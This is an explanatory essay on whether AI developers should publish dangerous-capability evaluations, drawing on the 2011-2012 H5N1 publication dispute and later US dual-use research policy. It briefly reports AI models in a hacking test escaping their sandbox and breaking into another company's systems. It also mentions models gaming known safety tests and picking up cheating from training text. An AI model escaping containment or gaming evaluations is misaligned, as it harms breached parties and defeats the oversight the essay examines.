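# Whether to publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

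## What a dangerous-capability evaluation reports, and what publishing it can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models. Outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test them. Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards.

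People disagree about how much of this work should be public. If a developer publishes only its conclusion, readers have to take it on trust, but publishing all the evidence may show them how to get dangerous help from the model. Life scientists had a similar argument in 2011 and 2012 over two papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus.

### The forms of test

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguished a model's ability to cause extreme harm from its propensity to do so. Dangerous-capability evaluations concern ability. Even a perfectly obedient model can score high on them, which is alarming because it would also obey a malicious user.

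The cheapest form of evaluation is the question set, or benchmark, a fixed list of questions that testers can reuse across models and a computer can usually grade. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats benchmarks as a baseline for comparing models. Benchmark scores rose early. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties (METR, 2026).

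In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers. They question the model over many turns, change their approach when an answer looks promising, and try to get around its safeguards. They can find dangers that nobody had thought to write a question about, but their work is harder to repeat because another team would have different conversations.

In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group ordinary tools such as a search engine, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. For *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for building a virus. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, against about 7% of the group with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance.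 The AI group did better on 16 of the 17 steps, which Active Site describes as a positive trend short of statistical significance.

Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a command line, and leave it to pursue a goal by itself. They are the natural way to test hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results from four of them, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz. Agent tasks can also go wrong in ways a questionnaire cannot. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, opens with OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models undergoing a hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

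Different forms of evaluation don't always give the same result. CSIS cites an experiment in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which covers eight sets of computer-based problems, also reports that novices gained substantially from AI. Active Site's trial, in which volunteers did hands-on work, detected little gain, but it used models from mid-2025, which later ones have far surpassed. A headline that "AI helps novices with biology" could be based on any of these results, so readers need to know the method to tell which.

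Two further choices affect the scores. The first is whether testers leave the safeguards on. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but has stricter safeguards, and Anthropic specifies in each part of the system card which of the two it tested. A score without safeguards (a pre-mitigation result) approximates the capability an attacker would have after defeating them. The second choice is how much elicitation to do, meaning work to bring out a model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools or further training. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step sharply improved its performance, so anyone who had tested it earlier would have underrated it. For this reason, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint research agenda, cautions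 that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

### The layers of information

A single evaluation produces several kinds of information, and a developer can release some without the rest.

| Layer | What it contains | What an honest reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Who tested which model, and when | Know that somebody looked |
| Verdict | The overall conclusion about risk | Hold the developer to its own policy |
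| Scores | Results, human comparisons, margins of error | Follow change from model to model |
| Method | Number and type of questions, graders, model version, safeguards on or off | Judge whether the scores support the verdict |
| Test items | The questions or tasks, with sample answers | Judge how hard and how relevant the test was |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and extra training | Judge whether the testers tried hard enough |
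| Transcripts | The full record of what the model wrote and did | Check the grading and notice what a summary missed |
| Specific weaknesses | A way round the safeguards, or an unrepaired software flaw the model found | Repair it |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes similar levels of disclosure for reviews that outsiders carry out inside a company. At the lowest level, the public learns nothing. At the next, it learns only that a review took place, which the paper warns can give false comfort if people take participation as proof of good practice. A summary report adds the findings, the access the evaluators had, and the limitations. Only a detailed report includes enough evidence for someone uninvolved in the review to question its conclusion.

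Reporting an evaluation's methods takes a lot of detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, lists 28 things a report should cover, including whether the testers decided before the test which score would count as alarming and whether the graders knew if a human or a machine had written the answer. Even small changes to a benchmark can affect how its score should be interpreted. OpenAI once turned a published multiple-choice benchmark into an open-ended one, which made it harder and more realistic, but outsiders could interpret the score only if they knew of the change. Such details would be of little help to someone planning a chemical or biological attack. Developers can also publish parts of test items, blacking out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in a sample question while leaving enough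 to show its difficulty.

The items in the lower rows of the table are more sensitive to publish. For example, a transcript of a successful hacking run shows readers how the hack was done. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biology evaluations divides these evaluations into parts similar to those in the table and proposes three tiers of audience, with the public receiving the least information.

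### What publication is for

The most obvious reason to publish an evaluation is to let others check a developer's claim. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Because the system card also described the tests, outside reviewers at MCNAIR could work out that this conclusion rested mostly on the model's failures of judgement and ideas in exercises run by people, and much less on its automated scores. They could not have learned this from the conclusion alone.

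McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries to show why such checks matter. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. AI developers also have a commercial interest in the results of their own safety tests.

Publication also helps other scientists check whether a result replicates. But McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not allow full replication, because the testers may have used a private version of the model or private questions.

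Users and lawmakers need less detail, just a rough idea of what a model can do, so that they neither panic nor become complacent. Some evidence suggests that results can steady people's judgments in this way. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk drew noticeably closer together after they saw the results of Active Site's trial. However, they saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so the convergence can't all be attributed to the trial.

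Finally, publication gives defenders time. A hospital network, software company or vaccine programme that learns in spring what models will probably be able to do by autumn can prepare over the summer. The warning matters most when a developer plans to release a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

These purposes require different layers of detail. A legislator can do a good deal with verdicts and scores, while a sceptical scientist wants the method and the elicitation. An engineer who must repair a flaw needs its full details quickly, but the general public does not. McCaslin and colleagues therefore propose that a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the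 independent body instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the body is competent and free to object. But even with a smaller audience, sharing carries risk. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), giving outside evaluators a company's internal results helps them verify its safety claims but makes a leak more likely.

### How publication could do harm

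The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Information Hazards* catalogues these risks but deliberately leaves aside how common the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Someone who calls something an information hazard therefore still has to argue how large the harm would be.

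For evaluations of AI, four kinds of harm matter.

Publishing an evaluation may teach a reader how to do the harmful thing. Bostrom calls the purest case a data hazard and gives the example of a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence. In an evaluation, the dangerous details are the test items with their answers, the transcripts, the specific weaknesses and the elicitation techniques. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a set of dangerous questions and answers can serve as training material for somebody else's model, and warn that an elicitation technique may work on similar models. A developer that publishes a technique after fixing its own product may therefore give it to users of a rival product that has not been fixed.

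**Attention.** Someone bent on harm must choose among countless options. Bostrom argued that pointing to a potent one shortens the search, even when the idea is already in print, and called this an attention hazard. An evaluation's verdict can therefore be its most sensitive layer, even though it gives no instructions. In June 2026 Anthropic published its view that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards. The statement contains no method, but such attackers can learn from it that the model is worth stealing or its safeguards worth breaking. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the 1940s, when the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb was supposedly that it was possible.

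Redacting particular passages does little to reduce the attention that information attracts, and may increase it. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considered rather dull, turned the book into a bestseller.

Publishing evaluation results could intensify competition between developers. Dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability, so a company that reads a competitor's hacking score may learn that it has fallen behind, and cut short its own safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell one another only when a model passes some high threshold, and withhold the details until release. The concern is strongest for unreleased models. After release it looks fairly weak, at least at present. Anthropic's September system card, for example, devotes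 some forty pages to general capabilities, and a competitor would learn more from those than from the biology results.

**Training data.** Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model may have seen the questions and answers from a published evaluation, in which case its score measures memory rather than capability. A model might also learn to behave well only on a known safety test. Shevlane and colleagues advise keeping some tests private for this reason, which is separate from preventing misuse. A more speculative concern is that models pick up bad conduct by reading about it. Models trained on a large body of text asserting that AI systems cheat did later cheat more, but that text ran to some 112 million words, far more than a two-hundred-page evaluation report, and ordinary later training removed the effect.

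### The added harm

Evaluators of AI models already use a test that can also be applied to decisions about publication. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to do harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. CSIS similarly considers what risk a model adds compared with the tools an actor already has. For a document, the test is what a capable wrongdoer could do after reading it that they could not have found out how to do anyway.

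The harm from publishing a technique comes from readers who could act on it but might not have discovered it themselves. Incompetent readers cannot use the information, and a national intelligence service may well have it already. How much a report reveals also depends on who can use the model. Withholding a benchmark score conceals little if the model is on general sale, because anyone can run the benchmark, but if the model is available only inside a company, the report may be the only source.

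A small example with invented figures shows how far reasonable people can diverge. An evaluator has found a way of prompting a model that greatly improves its hacking, and two reviewers, Ana and Ben, must advise whether to publish the technique. They agree on nearly everything:

- Publication would lead other companies to mend their safeguards, averting $10 million of damage.
- There is a 10% chance that a capable criminal group is looking for such a technique this year.
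- If the group gets it, there is a 20% chance that it carries out a $1 billion attack it could not otherwise have managed.

They differ on the chance that the group would find the technique without the report. Ana puts this at 90%, so the group would need the report only 10% of the time. The expected added harm is then 10% × 20% × 10% × $1 billion, or $2 million, and she advises publishing. Ben puts the chance at 30%, which makes the expected added harm 10% × 20% × 70% × $1 billion, or $14 million, and he advises against publishing. Publishing breaks even if the chance is 50%.

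Both are reasonable, and neither can look up the number, because nobody records how many criminals have failed to discover a technique. The best available evidence is indirect: whether independent testers have found the same technique, and whether versions of it already circulate.

Ana should also consider Bostrom's warning about ideas that are already public. Suppose publicity raised the chance that a group goes looking from 10% to 15%. The extra five points cover cases where the group would not otherwise have searched, so Ana can't discount the harm by assuming the group would have found the technique anyway. They add 5% × 20% × $1 billion, or $10 million, in expected harm, and Ana's answer changes too. Ben's answer could change in the other direction with time. Leaving publicity aside, if Ben expects the group's chance of finding the technique unaided to reach 80% within a year, publishing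 then would add $4 million in expected harm. Waiting a year would make sense as long as the warning was still worth more than that to the defenders.

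## The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012: redaction recommended, then dropped

In October 2011 a US advisory board faced a decision much like Ana and Ben's, but about a deadly flu virus. Two research teams had each written a paper on how the virus could become more contagious, and the board had to advise whether journals should publish them. It recommended publishing the conclusions without the details, but reversed itself four months later. It did so partly because of new evidence about the viruses and partly because the US government had found no way to give the missing details to the scientists who needed them.

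### Two teams and a virus

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that began infecting people in China in 1997, killing 6 of the first 18 known patients. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers. Nearly all of these people had caught the virus from poultry. It very rarely passed from person to person, and in 2011 scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily that way. A strain that did, and stayed anywhere near as lethal, might cause a catastrophic pandemic, but if no such strain could arise, governments might do better to spend their money on other threats.

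In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, convened a panel to set priorities for bird-flu research, and the panel called for experiments on how the virus might come to spread between people. NIH then funded several, including one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin-Madison and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a virologist at St Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis who sat on the panel, recalled in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that the panel's members had paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that worries about misuse "didn't really surface".

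Both teams separately produced viruses derived from H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists commonly use to predict how flu will behave in people. Kawaoka's virus was the milder of the two. It did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Experts never fully agreed on how dangerous Fouchier's virus was.

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. His dramatic language caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal *Nature*. Both manuscripts therefore had to cross a border, which later caused Fouchier a good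 deal of trouble.

### The board's first advice

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a board of outside experts, to review the papers. The board was created in response to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and led to calls for limits on what biologists could publish. Many scientists preferred to police themselves with the help of an advisory board. The board could not stop a publication, and it had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. In 2005 it had approved publishing two papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 Spanish flu virus. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board during the H5N1 dispute, later said he had some regrets about that decision and wished the members had had more time.

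This time the board took five and a half weeks. Couriers delivered the manuscripts to eight members, who were told to destroy them after reading, and the rest of the board soon joined the review. Members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions, without the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. They also wanted the authors to explain the benefits of the research and the safety precautions more fully. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, announced the advice on 20 December and passed it to the authors and journals as a request they were free to refuse.

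The board's members explained their reasoning in a *Science* article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. They feared that the details would help some person, group or government build a similar virus. But they also thought the world should know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that people could prepare. Their plan therefore did nothing about what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because anyone looking for a biological weapon would still learn from the published conclusions that this one was possible.

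Some members took a while to accept redaction. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, at first considered it a slippery slope, but the expert analysis convinced him that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher at the University of Minnesota, supported the research but stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication. "You can't unring a bell," he said. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the board also worried that a full account would encourage more laboratories to work with the viruses, and that one of them might accidentally release a virus.

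Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that ignorance was the greater danger. Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing* recounts how they reminded readers in January 2012 that highly virulent flu strains can emerge suddenly, and that scientists must understand how such strains work to watch for them effectively or develop vaccines efficiently. On this view, the passages proposed for redaction were the useful ones, because a laboratory testing samples from sick chickens needs to know which changes to look for, not just that H5N1 might adapt to mammals.

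Webster is hard to place on either side. He had helped set the research priorities that led to the experiments, but he also contributed substantially to the board's article defending redaction. Someone can think an experiment is worth doing for preparedness and still not want everyone to have the instructions.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who should have the details. Even the board accepted that flu researchers and health officials had a use for the full papers, so its plan depended on a way to give them only to those people.

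### Why selective sharing failed

The editors of *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to redact the papers, on condition that the US government set up a way for researchers and health officials to obtain the full versions. The government said in December that it was working on one.

The government had no system for passing such findings to vetted users. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one. He said he had told the board so, to no effect. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, Keim responded that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job".

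Part of the difficulty was practical, because somebody would have to decide who qualified, check their credentials, send them the material securely and deal with anyone who passed it on. Scientists in many countries monitor flu, so the list of readers could run into the hundreds. Checking professional credentials also wouldn't keep out every dangerous reader. Tu asks whether such a system would have stopped Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades doing anthrax research in US government laboratories and whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Many flu researchers had also already seen the two papers. Even Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who wanted this kind of research stopped altogether, thought that controls on publication were futile.

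US policy had no provision for a partly restricted paper, which the board wanted, either. Since 1985 it had called for the results of government-funded basic research to be openly available unless the government formally classified them. Classifying the papers would have brought them under existing security rules, but it would also have kept the details from most of the foreign scientists who monitored H5N1.

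Export-control law further complicated the plan to share the papers only with legitimate scientists. These laws regulate the sale or transfer abroad of equipment and information that could help to make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only as long as researchers share their results freely and openly, as Alice Gast, then president of Lehigh University, explained in *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012), a report by the US broadcaster NPR that GBH republished. Once the two teams agreed to limit who could read their papers, the exemption lapsed. They could no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues overseas, and they needed a licence to give the papers to many of the scientists the plan was meant to include.

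In the United States, telling a foreign national controlled information counts as an export even if the conversation takes place inside the country, according to the Congressional Research Service. A laboratory might therefore need a licence to brief its own foreign staff. When the board invited foreign experts to a meeting in March 2012, officials had to get licences from both the US and Dutch governments so that the experts could read the manuscripts. The experts read paper copies and then handed them back.

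Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly.

Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted an agreement under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research in return. H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers in Indonesia, and officials there could easily see redaction as a decision to withhold results from the countries most at risk. If such countries stopped sending samples, the damage to flu surveillance might outweigh any security gained from redaction.

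Keim later said that everyone had panned the redaction plan, including the government, "because they couldn't figure out how to do it".

### A moratorium and a meeting in Geneva

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced that they would suspend some of their work for 60 days. The moratorium covered experiments to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and any work with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies agreed to observe it. The moratorium did not cover publication, but the journals had separately agreed to hold the papers back.

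The board's members compared the situation to the 1970s, when biologists paused some genetic-engineering experiments and met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The flu researchers extended their own pause well beyond 60 days and ended it in January 2013. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service reported that the parties still had not agreed on how to control such research.

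WHO convened 22 people in Geneva on 16 and 17 February, most of them flu researchers. Fouchier, Kawaoka and Keim all attended. The participants read the full and redacted versions of the papers under strict security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because nobody could build a selective-access system quickly enough. They preferred full publication on public-health grounds, but only after WHO had explained the work to the public and experts had reviewed the safety of the laboratories.

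Some participants also argued that redaction would hide little, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. That is a good argument about experts, but David Franz, a member of the US board, had been thinking of "amateurs" as well as terrorists (quoted in Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*). Redaction would most hinder people who could follow instructions but not devise them. There may have been very few such people, since the Congressional Research Service judged that making the virus would take further knowledge and skill even with the published methods.

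The Geneva meeting is better evidence about the sharing system than about the overall balance of risk. The participants came from the field that would have used the system, and they thought it unworkable. But they also had a professional interest in open publication, and WHO had asked them to find practical solutions to the immediate problem and leave the wider debate for later. David Fidler, an international law expert at Indiana University, pointed out that the meeting had not ended the deadlock, because Keim and the US officials still opposed full publication. Fouchier said he was "pleasantly surprised" by how much the participants agreed on, while Keim was reportedly disappointed.

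In Geneva, the two research teams also presented unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, and explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets, which some readers of the original manuscripts had not realised. NIH asked both teams to revise their papers to reflect what they had presented, and called the board back to review the new versions.

### The second vote

The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. Members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts, then heard from the authors, flu experts and security officials, who gave a classified briefing. Board members reportedly questioned Fouchier for two hours.

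| | Kawaoka's paper | Fouchier's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Board's advice, November 2011 | Publish the conclusions without the details (unanimous) | Publish the conclusions without the details (unanimous) |
| Board's advice, March 2012 | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish the data and methods after scientific clarifications (12 to 6) |
| Publication | *Nature*, May 2012 | *Science*, June 2012 |

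The choice had changed since November. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had said it would be impossible to share the details with only some people. That left full publication or none. NSABB's later report, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), gives a milder account, in which officials said they had not yet identified a mechanism for restricted sharing but were still exploring the idea. Under either account, no mechanism was ready for the two papers, which needed an immediate decision.

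A member could therefore have changed their vote without changing their mind about the danger. Someone who ranked redaction first, full publication second and complete suppression third would have voted for redaction in November and for publication in March. NPR reported that losing the middle option was one big reason the board favoured publishing. Keim and several others still said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access.

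The members also had new evidence. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because neither described a virus that seemed both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data could improve surveillance and help governments decide which vaccines to stockpile, and they feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation against pandemics.

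The minority thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research, since his virus seemed as pathogenic as the natural strain he had started from. They also doubted the data would do much good soon. Existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a dangerous new strain before it spread, and focusing too much on the changes seen in the laboratory might distract people from different ones arising in nature.

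The disagreement about Fouchier's virus was over an ambiguous result. He had clarified that it killed ferrets only when researchers dosed them directly, not when they caught it through the air. But the board had noted in its November report that the natural virus was also lethal to ferrets only after direct dosing, so the result did not show that Fouchier had made a milder virus. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said no data had convinced him it was any less virulent than the natural strain. According to Keim, who would not reveal his own vote, even the twelve members in favour were uneasy about this uncertainty.

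Kawaoka thought the board had changed its mind because it now better understood the work's value to public health. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he said the authors had been able to explain how close the viruses then circulating in birds were to being able to spread between mammals.

Even the majority advised against adding anything to the papers that would enable someone to make an H5N1 virus that was both highly pathogenic and airborne. They also urged the government to build a system for sharing sensitive findings before the next such case.

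On 20 April, Collins announced that he and the Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the board's advice. By then the government had issued a new policy for spotting risky research earlier. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

### Osterholm's complaint

Osterholm had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On 12 April he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official in charge of science policy, and it soon leaked to the press. He wrote that the March meeting "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had been looking for a way out of an awkward position when they should have been weighing risks and benefits, though he did not suspect a sinister motive.

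CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports Osterholm's specific objections. Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News, though the outlet also covered NIH's reply at length. He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did similar research, so the board's decision would affect their work. He also objected that nobody from the front line of H5N1 surveillance spoke, although the supposed benefit to surveillance was a main argument for publication. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended. It omitted, for example, the risk that irresponsible researchers would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories.

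Osterholm also disclosed that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further, unpublished result that raised similar concerns. He argued that the board would soon face the same question again, and that officials had therefore only "kicked the can down the road".

Patterson replied on 25 April, and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarised her letter. She wrote that she had circulated a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from Osterholm. According to her, an official from the US Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance, and many members had told her they found the security briefing thorough. On disinterested experts, she wrote that the board's own members had been chosen for their impartial advice. She added that Osterholm had confused the question of what to do about two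 manuscripts with the wider question of policy.

Osterholm wrote that he had recommended independent experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson wrote that NIH had received no suggestions from him. Her answer on surveillance is only partly convincing, because senior officials are not the field workers Osterholm had in mind. Her answer on impartiality did not remove the conflict of interest, because NIH had paid for the research, managed the board, and funded some of its members. Imperiale admitted that the thought of biting the hand that fed him had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience in supporting both papers. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute that had funded the experiments, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

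Relman's complaint was narrower and harder to dismiss. The members first saw some of the new data at the meeting, before peer review, and he did not have enough time to assess it, even though the new data was a large part of the case for reversing the earlier advice.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier still could not publish after the American board voted in his favour. A European Union regulation requires a licence to send certain sensitive technology outside the EU, and its list of controlled items includes highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. *Science* is an American journal, so the Dutch government decided that sending it the revised manuscript would be an export. Enemark reports that no European government had previously required an export permit for a scientific manuscript.

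The American debate had taken Dutch officials by surprise, and an export licence was the only instrument they could see, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate*, a talk by the Dutch biosecurity researcher van der Bruggen (2015). They also had to act before Fouchier submitted the paper because, as he explained to NPR, the US Constitution would protect *Science*'s right to publish once the journal had it.

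The regulation exempts "basic scientific research", and Fouchier insisted that his work qualified. Van der Bruggen found him inconsistent, because at other times Fouchier had described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines, which sounds more like applied research. Fouchier at first said he would publish without a licence. Doing so could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. *Science* published his paper in June.

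Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, because the centre had received its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The appeal court did not decide whether the work was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that Dutch scientists generally believed they still had to apply. He added that a paper in a journal published and read only within the EU should formally need no licence, although anything online crosses borders within minutes.

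Enemark criticises the law for giving the Dutch government only two options, censorship or full publication. He proposes a third, a permit for "targeted export" that would let researchers send their findings to selected recipients. This resembles the American board's original plan, but with a legal basis. Somebody would still have to choose the recipients and keep the information secure.

### Benefit and harm since publication

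*Nature*'s editors announced that they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future. They had commissioned their own risk assessment, which favoured full publication. The editors of *Science*, by contrast, supported an international system for giving sensitive findings to people with a need to know.

It is hard to tell which of the predictions made in 2012 came true. Supporters of publication argued plausibly that it would help surveillance. The genetic changes that Fouchier's team identified had all appeared separately in wild viruses, and some experts thought that finding them together would give early warning of a pandemic. Others doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the information. Osterholm said that experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the information would not fundamentally change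 their work without major new resources. Kawaoka thought that looking for dangerous traits in a virus was more important than watching for particular genetic changes, which suggests that a published list would be of limited use by itself.

A convincing success would be health officials acting sooner because the papers let them recognise a dangerous virus they would otherwise have missed. It is difficult to establish that they would have missed it without the papers, because other flu research was advancing at the same time.

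The evidence on harm is no better. Van der Bruggen's history of the dispute, which runs to 2015, mentions no misuse of either paper, but it is a short talk and not a thorough search. By then the debate had shifted from terrorism towards laboratory safety, partly because of accidents in 2014 at US federal laboratories, where workers shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten samples of smallpox. Those accidents concerned how laboratories handled microbes, so they provide little evidence about the danger of publishing a method.

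Even a long period without an attack would be weak evidence that publishing the papers was safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the papers raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That tenfold increase would be a strong reason not to publish. But the chance of getting through ten years without such an attack would fall only from about 99.9% to about 99%, so we should expect a decade without one either way. Enemark, writing almost five years after the papers came out, still described "deep uncertainty about the benefits and risks of publication".

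## The US rules that followed the H5N1 papers

On 29 March 2012, as the advisory board met to reconsider the two papers, the US government published a four-page policy for spotting such research sooner. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, had demanded to know why the board considered the risk of misuse only after the teams finished their experiments. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, replied a few days later that the government "until now has not needed to have a system in place" for restricting results, as Tu recounts.

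Over the next fourteen years, officials moved the main decision from the finished paper to the grant application. A funding agency can ask for a safer experiment or decline to pay for it. Once the experiment is over, colleagues have probably heard about the results, and the government can do little except classify them or ask the authors to withhold some of them. But reviewers of a proposal have to guess what the experiment will show, and outsiders may never learn what the reviewers decided or why.

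| Measure | Research covered | Who decided | Influence over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 policy | Federally funded work with 15 pathogens and toxins | Funding agency | Communication plans, requests to redact, classification |
| September 2014 policy | The same agents, at institutions with federal funding | Institution, then funding agency | Communication plans |
| October 2014 pause | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Funding agency | None |
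| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Funding agency, advised by a health department panel | Panel considered whether researchers would communicate responsibly |
| May 2024 policy | Both kinds of research, with a longer list of agents | Institution and agency, plus the department for the riskiest work | Communication plans |
| May 2025 order | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" | White House, through the agencies | None |
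| July 2026 policy | Dangerous work with any biological agent | Outright funding ban, with a new body to review borderline cases | Grant conditions, advice to journals |

### The dual-use policies of 2012 and 2014

The 2012 policy covered "dual-use research of concern", the government's term for legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. CIDRAP's *US debuts life sciences dual-use research policy* (2012) reports that agencies had to review the work they funded or were considering funding on 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, anthrax and Ebola. When an agency found a risky project, it had to agree on a plan with the scientists to reduce the risk.

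The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that the plan might specify where and when the scientists would communicate their results, what they would include, and possibly who would receive them. If no plan could reduce the risk enough, the agency had to consider asking for voluntary redaction, classifying the research, or ending its funding. Voluntary redaction had just failed for H5N1, and the policy did not create the missing system for passing details to vetted scientists. It included a warning that restricting publication might trigger export controls.

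Agencies had to tell the White House how many such projects they had, but the public got no equivalent list. NIH had already searched its portfolio and found fewer than ten studies that needed further attention.

In September 2014 a companion policy made universities and other research institutions responsible for the first review of projects. Any institution that received federal funding and worked on any of the 15 agents had to set up a committee to identify risky projects and help manage them. *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*, the White House announcement of the policy, cited that year's accidents at American laboratories.

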